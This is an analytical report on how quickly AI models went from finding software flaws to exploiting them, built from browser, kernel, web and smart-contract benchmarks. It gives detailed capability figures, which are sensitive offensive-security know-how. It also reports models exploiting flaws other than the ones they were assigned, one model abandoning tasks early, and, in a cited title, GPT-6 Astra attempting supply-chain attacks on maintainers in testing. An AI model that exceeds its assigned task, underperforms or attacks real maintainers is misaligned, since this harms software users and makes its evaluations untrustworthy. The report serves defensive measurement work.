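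The 2025 list included tiny open-source models and chatbots that forgot each message before the next, while for 2026 Forescout chose successors to its best performers and new models with good benchmark scores. This change in selection alone would raise every pass rate. Forescout also changed the procedure, letting the 2026 models work alone as agents with command-line access. It listed five of the 2026 models, each beside a 2025 model from the same developer. Three of the five older models wrote the easier exploit with human help, but only two of the newer ones wrote it alone. One newer model, GPT-5.3-codex, refused, which reflects its propensity and is little evidence of whether it could have written the exploit.

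In 2025, Forescout counted most partly correct answers on the cipher task as passes. If it had required full marks, the pass rate would have been 25% instead of 45%. Two exercises of each kind is also a very small sample, and Forescout sells protection against the attacks it tested for.

The 2026 results include one comparison between identifying a flaw and exploiting that same flaw. In the easier exploit task, seven of the eight models identified the flaw. Four of those seven exploited it, and the other three produced only a crash. Four models went on to the harder task, where all four identified the flaw and two exploited it. This comparison is better evidence of a gap between finding and acting than the year-to-year change, although it covers only two flaws and gives no dates.

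Forescout also asked the eight models to look for a serious flaw in an old version of OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Only three succeeded, in five of the 40 runs. Kimi K2.5, which had written both exploits, reported only false flaws in all five of its runs. Comparing finding the flaw in OpenNDS (three models) with writing the easier exploit (four models) would make it look as if acting comes first.

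Publication also added a delay. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* dates the 2025 study to 10 July, more than two months after the last tests. Defenders who relied on the study lost that much of any warning it gave.

### The autonomy map

A November 2026 survey by Lbath and colleagues, whose lead author works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests that there is no lag. The researchers used AI agents to search more than 50,000 sources for evidence of what AI systems had done. They turned this evidence into a map of 128 dated steps, which two of the authors reviewed. The dates below come from the 85 steps that rest on direct evidence from real software.

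The map rates autonomy by how much of the work is left to a person:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advises a person who does all the work |
| A2 | Carries out steps that a person specifies |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target with no human intervention |
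| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods |

A level counts only if most of the system's results are correct. Lbath and colleagues call results "expert" when they are right as often as a human expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published a figure for experts.

Discovery and validation both reached A4 in June 2025, and both reached A4 with expert correctness in August, so the lag by these dates is zero. This is because Lbath and colleagues' definition of validation requires only a proof of concept, not a working exploit. The map therefore compares finding a flaw with confirming it, and an agent that checks its discoveries before reporting them does both in the same run.

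When the same reports date both abilities, the lag has to be zero, and this was the case for both dates. The June evidence for both tasks came from a single agent called XBOW. Organisations that pay for reports of flaws through the HackerOne platform had judged 72% of its 886 closed reports to be genuine. The August evidence for both tasks came from one system that looked for flaws in Android apps, and 97% of its reported zero-days were confirmed.

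The order changes at other levels of the map. The table gives the first month in which a system reached each level or a higher one.

| Level | Available to | Discovery | Validation | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3, mostly correct | At least its developer | October 2024 | May 2024 | −5 months |
| A3, expert | At least its developer | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 months |
| A4, mostly correct | At least its developer | June 2025 | June 2025 | 0 |
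| A4, mostly correct | Anyone who signs up | November 2025 | September 2025 | −2 months |
| A4, mostly correct | Anyone, as open weights | April 2026 | April 2026 | 0 |

The negative lags don't show that models learn to exploit flaws before they can find them. The May 2024 date comes from an Nvidia post about analysing vulnerabilities that were already public, which requires neither finding a flaw nor exploiting one. Small differences also depend on which source happened to come out first. In discovery, the first public system to reach A4 arrived 5.0 months after the first system of any kind, but Lbath and colleagues give a range of 2.8 to 9.9 months if the earliest source at either end is left out. For validation, the delay was 2.3 months, with a range of 0.1 to 9.9. A two-month difference between the tasks is much smaller than the width of either range.

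Even the June date is uncertain, because XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before sending them. If reports reviewed by staff didn't count, discovery and validation would both move to August, and the lag would still be zero. Lbath and colleagues recorded working exploits only as one outcome of validation, so measuring the lag L(θ) would require returning to their sources to date the first unattended exploits separately.

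## How quickly did models go from finding browser and operating-system flaws to exploiting them?

The best evidence of the lag between finding a flaw and exploiting it comes from browsers and operating systems, because testers have given several models the same flaws and counted crashes separately from working exploits. In the tests with the fewest obstacles, the lag was at most a few months. It is harder to measure when the software's defences are on or when the model has to discover the flaw itself.

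### The Firefox 147 test

By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly solved the CyberGym benchmark, so Anthropic built a harder test from known Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them, but its training data might have described some of them. The team therefore told it to search the current version of Firefox, where any flaw it found had to be new.

Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. The flaw was in the JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages. While the team checked and submitted that report, the model produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. By the end, it had searched nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic had sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. According to Carlini and colleagues, every report described a real bug. The bugs included the 22 security flaws, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those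 14 were equal in number to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025.

Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and told it to read and write a file on the target machine, as an attacker would. Two of several hundred attempts succeeded, and the attempts cost about $4,000 in total. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one. Both successes depended on the testers having removed some of the browser's defences, most importantly the sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do through a flaw in the engine. Anthropic said that Firefox's full set of defences would have been effective against both exploits.

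When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had produced 181 working exploits on the same test and gained partial control in 29 further attempts. Almost all the successes relied on the same two flaws, so the increase from 2 to 181 shows that Mythos Preview could exploit a promising flaw repeatedly, but not that it could exploit many more flaws than Opus 4.6.

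Carlini and colleagues also described attacks on complete systems, including one in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another case, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. The ability therefore extended beyond a weakened test browser, but a few successes without a success rate aren't enough to determine when the lag between finding flaws and exploiting them ended.

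A much broader test gave a less dramatic result. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, once for each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters the programs. It grades the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took complete control (level 5) of ten fully patched programs.

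The model turned ten of about 600 crashes into attacks, or less than 2%. A single run leaves little time to develop an attack, and many of the crashes may be impossible to exploit. Still, although the model had largely closed the gap between finding and exploiting flaws in Firefox, it exploited very few of the flaws it found when working this quickly across ordinary software.

### From patch to exploit

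*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) counted distinct flaws, which makes its results more useful for calculating conversion rates. Finding a flaw in this study meant reproducing it from its patch. This is easier than discovering one in millions of lines of code, because a patch shows which lines the maintainers changed and so roughly where the flaw was.

For Firefox, the team used 18 patches to the JavaScript engine from versions 148 and 149. Each model received the code change, a severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. An input counted as a proof of concept only if it crashed the old copy and left the new one running. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the engine's code should not be able to reach. The models attacked only the engine, so taking over a whole browser would have required further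 steps.

For Windows, the team used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The models worked from the compiled program, without source code. A proof of concept had to crash the machine, and an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of it. In both tests, each model had three attempts at every flaw.

| Software | Model | Proofs of concept | Exploits | Conversion rate |
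|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox (18 patches) | Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Firefox (18 patches) | Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Firefox (18 patches) | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Windows (21 patches) | Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Windows (21 patches) | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Windows (21 patches) | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 | 44% |

Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.8 was mostly in exploiting flaws. On Windows, it triggered crashes from only three more flaws than Opus 4.8 did, but it exploited eight, while Opus 4.8 exploited none. With so few flaws, the difference between Mythos Preview's results on Firefox (57%) and Windows (44%) could easily be due to chance.

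These results limit how long the Firefox lag could have been. If the threshold is 40% of the 18 flaws, a model needs at least eight to pass. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, reproduced only two, so the first Anthropic model to pass the threshold for finding must have come later. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, exploited exactly eight and was the first model in the study to pass the threshold for acting. Going by these public dates, the lag was less than about four and a half months. It could have been zero if no model before Mythos Preview reproduced at least eight.

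The lag depends on the threshold. At 10%, Opus 4.5 passed for finding, with two flaws, but Opus 4.6, which was searching Firefox in February 2026, exploited only one and failed for acting, so the lag was at least two months. On Windows, Mythos Preview exploited 38% of the flaws, one exploit short of a 40% threshold, so at that threshold the lag had not ended when Xiao and colleagues published in June.

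Anthropic released Opus 4.8 after announcing Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.8 was clearly the weaker model. In several attempts on Windows, it built most of the components of an exploit but could not combine them. Anyone who followed only Anthropic's generally available models would have concluded in June that the lag between finding and exploiting Firefox flaws had not ended, although Mythos Preview had ended it two months earlier. Release dates within a model family are therefore a poor guide to the order in which abilities arrive, unless testers also include models withheld from general release.

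Exploiting a flaw remained much more expensive than reproducing it, even for a model that could do both. Mythos Preview's 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total, or $120 each, and its eight exploits cost $15,700, or almost $2,000 each. Each exploit therefore cost about 16 times as much as a crash, which is close to Anthropic's rough estimate for Opus 4.6. Exploits took relatively little extra time. On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and its first exploit in just under an hour, and it finished all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours.

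The Windows results also show how hard it is to tell which flaws can't be exploited. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those and fully exploited one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". A conversion rate calculated only on flaws that human experts consider exploitable would have left out that success.

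### A ladder with five rungs

The Firefox and Windows totals don't show where the failed attempts got stuck. Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to record this. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome and several other browsers, and divides exploitation into 16 abilities that a program can check automatically. The abilities form five tiers, each of which makes the next one possible:

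1. The model's input reaches the faulty code.
2. The input triggers the flaw, usually by causing a crash.
3. The model uses the flaw to read or change memory in a controlled way, inside the engine's sandbox.
4. The model learns about or changes memory outside the sandbox.
5. The model takes control of the program and runs code of its own.

Each model received a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It had three attempts of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. All the engine's normal defences, including the sandbox, were on. The percentages in the table are the share of flaws that a model carried forward from the previous tier.

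| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Took full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 (90%) | 35 (95%) | 21 (60%) | 18 (86%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 (66%) | 13 (48%) | 2 (15%) | 0 (0%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 (59%) | 12 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 (58%) | 16 (70%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 (34%) | 3 (23%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |

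Mythos Preview took full control through 18 of the 37 flaws it triggered, a conversion rate of 49%. No other model in the table took full control through any flaw. GPT-5.5 came closest. It redirected the program on one flaw but did not run its own code, and it completed that attack when Lee and Brumley ran the model in OpenAI's own coding tool.

Escaping the sandbox was the hardest step for Mythos Preview, as it was for the other models. It controlled memory inside the sandbox with 35 flaws but escaped with only 21 of them. Lee and Brumley remark that it met no boundary on the ladder, but this applies only to those 21 flaws. The eight publicly available models in the study controlled memory inside the sandbox 54 times, counting each model and flaw separately, and only GPT-5.5 went further, on two flaws.

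The sandbox explains only part of the difference between the models. If Opus 4.7 had matched Mythos Preview's rates for the last two steps, its 12 flaws would have led to about six full exploits. Mythos Preview reached 18 because it also lost far fewer flaws at earlier steps. This fits the chain-of-steps model, although the steps here differ greatly in difficulty.

More turns would probably not have been enough for the weaker models to succeed, since they stopped with widely varying amounts of their budget left and did not cluster at the limit. In the runs that reached each stage, Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to control memory inside the sandbox and 206 to get beyond it. Lee and Brumley write that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last, but these averages increase by much less than that.

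The kind of flaw also made less difference to Mythos Preview. The public models did best with flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. Most had trouble with flaws in the part of the engine that rewrites code to run faster, because exploiting them requires working out how several stages of rewriting interact. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both kinds. A developer that tested a weaker model on one kind of flaw could therefore have misjudged the lag for another.

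### 898 flaws and two hours

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind, starts with flaws that have already been found. It gave models a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it, withheld the patch, and asked them to produce an attack that runs code without permission. A model's success rate is therefore also its rate of converting known flaws into working attacks.

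The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model had one two-hour attempt at each task with standard defences off. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and repeated the tasks that a model had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17%) | 45 |
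| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13%) | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6%) | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (2%) | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (1%) | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 17% is far below the roughly 50% it reached with patched browser and Windows flaws. Its single attempt and the time limit explain some of the difference. In a six-hour version, it was still solving new tasks at the end, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Many of the flaws also came from automated tools that record any crash, and Wang and colleagues do not know how many are exploitable. All the models together, including in the longer runs, exploited 239 of the flaws, and Mythos Preview exploited 66% of those in two hours.

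Standard defences stopped most of the attacks. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and Opus 4.6's fell from 15 to zero. The lag between finding flaws and exploiting them will therefore be shorter when measured with the defences off than on a normally configured machine. The models' ranking also depended on the target, with GPT-5.5 exploiting nearly twice as many kernel flaws as Mythos Preview.

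The newer model, Opus 4.7, solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues read its records and found that it often gave up early after deciding that nobody could exploit the flaw. Some of those decisions may have been correct, but when a model stops trying, its score can understate its capability.

In the same tests, models sometimes found a flaw and exploited it in a single run. Mythos Preview ran code without permission in another 69 tasks by using a different flaw from the one the testers had given it, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes. Usually the model noticed a more useful flaw near the original one. In rarer cases, it decided that it could not use the original flaw and searched for another. Some of these may have been known flaws in old software that the models remembered, but when a model did discover the flaw itself, there was no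 time to warn anyone before it acted.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, ExploitBench was no longer hard enough for the leading models. OpenAI reported a score of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Gooding explains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that this score combines the abilities a model shows over five attempts at each flaw. It is therefore a different measure from the number of flaws that give full control.

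If the score is the average share of the 16 abilities, Sol's 78.5% makes it likely, but not certain, that it fully exploited some of the flaws. Fourteen of the abilities come before the last tier, so a model that always got beyond the sandbox but never took full control could score as much as 87.5%. But a model that never got beyond the sandbox could score at most 9 out of 16, or 56%, so Sol must have got out with at least half the flaws. Mythos Preview went on to take full control in 86% of such cases. If Sol was similar, it exploited a large share of the 41. Astra must have taken full control through every flaw in at least one of the five attempts, because its score was perfect.

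On this reading, OpenAI's models took about one generation, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, to go from triggering most of the flaws to exploiting many of them, and two generations to exploit all of them. Anthropic's step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was also one generation. The lag may have started before GPT-5.5, though, if an earlier OpenAI model could already trigger most of the flaws.

Astra may have done so well partly because its training data covered the flaws. They were public, and explanations of how to exploit some of them exist online. OpenAI warned that this could have raised the score. In one task, Gooding reports, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

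To check for this, OpenAI built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. The company calls it ExploitBench (June–August 2026), according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also did substantially better than Sol on these flaws, and it discovered two unknown ones. Astra's improvement over Sol was therefore real, but this result doesn't show how much memory contributed to the 100%.

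OpenAI reported that Sol solved 30.3% of ExploitGym's tasks and Astra 42.4%. These figures are not strictly comparable with GPT-5.5's 13%, because OpenAI's set-up may have differed from the two-hour test. But Astra's score is well above the 27% that all the earlier models had solved between them. If OpenAI used the same definition of success, at least 15% of the tasks had exploitable flaws that no earlier model had managed to exploit, so the low conversion rate in May was partly due to the models' limited ability and not only to the flaws.

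The public evidence on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, covers only finding flaws, so it doesn't show whether the model can also exploit them. TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. An earlier model in the family, GLM-5.1, triggered 13 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench but did not gain full control through any of them.

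OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on complete systems. They gave it source code, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Gooding reports that Astra found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a complete attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Astra also took no more than 12 hours to find and exploit flaws in an operating-system kernel hardened with extra protections.

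OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Given suitable tools, a model at that level can discover unknown flaws and work out new attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. Six months earlier, Anthropic's best result in exploiting the Firefox flaws it had discovered was two successes against a browser with its sandbox removed.

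### 948 ways into Linux

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) describes the company's largest published run, in which a system of AI agents searched the Linux kernel for flaws, confirmed them, exploited them and wrote patches. Nobody told the agents where to look. They used GPT-6 Cyber, a new security model, and attacked virtual machines running a standard version of Linux with its protections on.

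Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) lists the number left at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws exploited | 948 |

All 948 let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. An attacker would first need another way to get onto the machine.

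OpenAI counted 948 distinct exploits after analysing which were variants of one another and what fixes they required. Dividing 948 by the 1,724 reproduced flaws gives a conversion rate of 55%. This could be too low, because the 1,724 may include duplicates that OpenAI merged only at the last stage. Using the 1,169 exploits counted before merging gives 68%. Some of the flaws that were not exploited may not give an attacker any extra control. Both rates are higher than the roughly 50% that Mythos Preview achieved when it started from patches, even though the OpenAI system had to discover its own flaws.

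In July, OpenAI had done a similar run with GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 166 distinct flaws for about $514,000, or $3,100 each. The October run exploited nearly six times as many at about $1,280 each, after Linux developers had spent three more months fixing flaws. The July total counts only exploited flaws, so it's unclear whether the new model was better at finding flaws, exploiting them or both.

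In both runs, the same system found the flaws and exploited them within days, so neither shows a measurable lag. The earlier evidence for Linux follows the same pattern as Firefox. Anthropic reported in March that Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Linux kernel, and Carlini and colleagues reported in April that Mythos Preview had written Linux exploits that gave a user full control. The public reports of finding flaws and exploiting them were therefore about a month apart.

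Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the new model also found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found 14 of that severity in February. The comparison shows how many more flaws a newer model and a larger effort can find, but we can't tell from the count of 81 what share of those flaws the model could exploit.

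### Did the gap close or move?

Almost every result so far comes from a target that many models could attack in some form. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built FrontierCyber to include targets that those models could not attack. It has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no flaws planted by the testers. In each challenge, the model receives a goal, such as changing a protected message on a phone. Some challenges can be solved with a known flaw, while others require finding a new one.

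Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two generations of models on 226 challenges, grouped by how difficult the testers expected them to be. Astra solved 86 (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The expected difficulty did not predict the results very well. Sol did about equally well on the first three groups, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. But most of the medium and hard challenges went unsolved, as did all seven elite ones. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of Astra's successes was against a browser engine with the browser's sandbox off, a concession Anthropic had also made for Opus 4.6.

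Irregular's results and OpenAI's report that Astra broke into a hardened kernel and an official browser release can both be right, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI's experts gave the model source code, dozens of helpers and more than a day of work on a single target, and the two teams may have meant different things by "hardened". A success under those conditions proves that the capability exists, while Irregular's results suggest that it was still unreliable across targets.

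The studies also differ in how much of the finding they leave to the model, which affects what an unsolved task means.

| Test | What the model starts with | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's search of Firefox | The browser's code | No attack required |
| Firefox 147 exploits | Flaws that Opus 4.6 had found | Sandbox and some others off |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | A patch | Engine tested on its own |
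| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | A patch, without source code | Kernel protections on |
| ExploitBench | A patch and a description | On |
| ExploitGym | An input that triggers the flaw | Off, then on |
| OpenAI's Linux run | The kernel, with no flaw pointed out | On |
| FrontierCyber | A goal on a real system | Depends on the challenge |

When a model is given a patch or a triggering input and still fails, it is mostly because it couldn't exploit the flaw. The gap between finding and exploiting has closed on the ExploitBench flaws, where the best result rose from 18 of 41 in May to a perfect score in September, though the model may have relied partly on memory. On FrontierCyber, a model could fail because it found no flaw or because it couldn't exploit one it had found. Irregular scored only whether the model reached the goal, so its results can't establish that there is now a gap between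 finding and exploiting on these harder targets, only that doing both remains difficult.

Finding flaws may now be a larger obstacle than exploiting them on such systems. Astra could exploit every V8 flaw when it had the patch, and OpenAI's Linux system exploited at least half of the flaws it reproduced. If the same holds for harder targets, a model that finds a serious flaw will often be able to exploit it within hours or days, so defenders will have little warning. If the remaining failures are instead like those of Opus 4.7 at the V8 sandbox, Astra has already found flaws in many unsolved challenges that it cannot exploit, and a later model could exploit them. Testers could distinguish these cases by recording whether the model had correctly identified a flaw before it stopped in each failed challenge.

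## Does finding also come first in web applications and smart contracts?

Taking over a browser requires many steps after a model has found a flaw, but in web applications and smart contracts a single request or transaction may be enough. Under the chain-of-steps model, the lag between finding and acting should therefore be shorter or absent. In several benchmarks, models seem to be able to act on flaws before they can find them, although much of this reversal comes from how testers set and score the tasks.

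### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reward an organisation pays for reporting a flaw in its software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 flaws from 25 real systems. Each flaw had earned a bounty of between $10 and $30,485, and each has three tasks. In Detect, an agent received the code and a running copy of the system, but no hint about the flaw. In Exploit, it also received the full bug report. In Patch, it received details of the flaw and had to repair it without breaking anything else. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

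| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
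| Custom agent, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Claude Code and Codex CLI are coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. The custom agents used a simpler scaffold that ran commands in a terminal.

Every agent in *BountyBench* did far better at exploiting a flaw it had been told about than at detecting one it hadn't. In the published version, the lowest Exploit rate, 17.5%, is higher than the best Detect rate.

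One of the flaws was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Its code did not check who owned a project before deleting it, so a user could delete another organisation's project. An agent that had read the bug report only had to log in and request the deletion, while an agent without the report had to find one missing check in the whole codebase. All eight agents spent more on Detect than on Exploit, from about two to nine times as much.

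However, the Detect score measures more than finding. To pass, an agent had to submit an exploit that worked on the flawed version and failed on a repaired one. An agent that correctly described the missing check but failed to delete the project would have scored zero. Codex CLI with o3-high passed Detect on 5 of the 40 flaws. If it could exploit the flaws it found as often as the ones it was told about (47.5%), it found about 26% of the 40. The flaws it found were probably easier than average, so the true figure is likely between 12.5% and 26%. That is still well below its Exploit rate, even though this agent refused to continue 14.1% of the time on safety grounds.

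### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that holds and transfers money according to its code. It runs on a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. No person has to approve a transaction, so a flaw in the code can let a stranger withdraw other people's funds.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark that the company built with the investment firm Paradigm from 117 flaws in 40 code audits. In the Detect task, an agent reviews a whole codebase and is scored on how many of the auditors' flaws it reports. In the Exploit task, it has to drain money from contracts on a private test blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on Exploit. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, which covers a version with 120 flaws, reports a top Detect score of 45.6%, from Claude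 Opus 4.6, and a top patching score of 41.5%.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) ran the Detect and Exploit tasks with 15 combinations of model and settings, and 11 scored higher on Exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, with 61% on Exploit and 29% on Detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the exceptions, with 32% on Exploit and 35% on Detect.

The explanation for BountyBench doesn't apply to EVMbench, which doesn't normally tell agents about the flaw in Exploit. Part of the explanation for EVMbench is that Exploit uses only 24 of the flaws, which may be easier than the rest. The goals also differ. OpenAI explains that in Exploit an agent can keep trying until the money is gone, while in Detect it sometimes stops after reporting one flaw and misses the others. Some Detect scores may also be too low, because the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least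 four of the "high severity" flaws could not be exploited in practice, and an agent that correctly ignored them would have lost marks.

Later models have nearly caught up on Detect. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported 66% for GPT-5.5 and 52% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 reached 81% when it could consult a library of 83 auditing guides. These scores are generous in that they don't penalise false reports. Without the guides, GPT-5.5 made 274 reports, of which 79 matched a known flaw.

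GPT-5.3-Codex reached the 60% threshold for acting when OpenAI released it on 5 February 2026. No model in these tests reached that threshold for finding until GPT-5.5 did on 23 April. The measured lag from finding to acting is therefore about minus two and a half months. The two scores cover different sets of flaws and reward different things, so the negative lag doesn't mean that models were exploiting flaws they couldn't find.

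### When the marking decides the order

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 541 real attacks on smart contracts. In the Detect task, an agent had to name the faulty function and choose the type of flaw from five options. In the Exploit task, the agent was told the function and the type of flaw, and could use a tool to test each attempt. The Exploit score is the share of the real attacker's profit that the agent took, averaged over 200 cases.

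| Model | Named function and type | Named function | Exploit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 48.8% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 47.5% | 20.2% |

The official marking requires a model to name both the function containing the flaw and the type of flaw. By that standard, four of these five models did better at exploiting than at detecting. If naming the function is enough, all five did better at detecting. The models often labelled an accounting error as price manipulation, and Huang and colleagues accept that the boundary between the two is ambiguous. A model that names the right function but mislabels the flaw may well know enough to exploit it, so the official score probably understates how well the models find flaws.

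Memorization has the opposite effect, because reports of older attacks are more likely to be in the training data and often identify the function at fault. On attacks from 2025 onwards, Opus 4.7's Detect score fell from 36% to 21%, while its Exploit score fell only from 45% to 39%. A test based on famous old attacks can therefore make finding look more advanced than it is.

### Using a given flaw and doing both unaided

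Most of these scores compare how often a model finds a flaw with how often it exploits a flaw that somebody else has found, and either rate can be higher. Defenders often care more about when a model can do both unaided. A model has to find a flaw before it can exploit it unaided, so this ability can arrive at the same time as the ability to find flaws, but not earlier.

A high score for using known flaws also means a short lag between finding and acting. Suppose that a model family finds 30% of flaws today and improves by 3 percentage points a month, and that the threshold for both finding and acting is 30%. If its models can use 90% of the flaws they find, they must find 33% of all flaws to use 30%, which takes about a month. If they can use only 40% of the flaws they find, they must find 75%, which takes 15 months.

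EVMbench seems close to the one-month case. The Decoder reports that exploit success rose from 63% to 96% when agents were given hints about where the flaw was. If agents exploit 96% of the flaws they find, they found about 66% of all the flaws without hints. The hints may have helped with more than finding the flaw, but the result suggests that most failures happened because the agents had not found it.

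The other comparison, between finding a flaw and exploiting a known one, matters for N-days, which are flaws already made public. An attacker who reads about a flaw doesn't need a model that can find it. If defenders had waited for models to become good at finding smart-contract flaws, they would have been warned only after models could already exploit published ones.

### Counting stolen money

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench in a project with Anthropic. It gives an agent a contract that somebody has robbed in real life, asks it to find a flaw and exploit it in a simulation, and adds up the money taken. Cheng and colleagues updated the test with 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026 and gave each model eight attempts. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, which was $15 million more than the next model. The money taken had doubled every 1.1 months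 among models before Claude Opus 4.5, and has doubled every 0.7 months since. (The original post on SCONE-bench gives 1.3 months for the earlier period.)

Like FrontierCyber's, this combined score can't show a lag between finding a flaw and using it, because a model that steals nothing may have found no flaw or found one it couldn't use. A model that steals from a contract has done both, so the share of contracts it steals from is a minimum for the share of flaws it can find.

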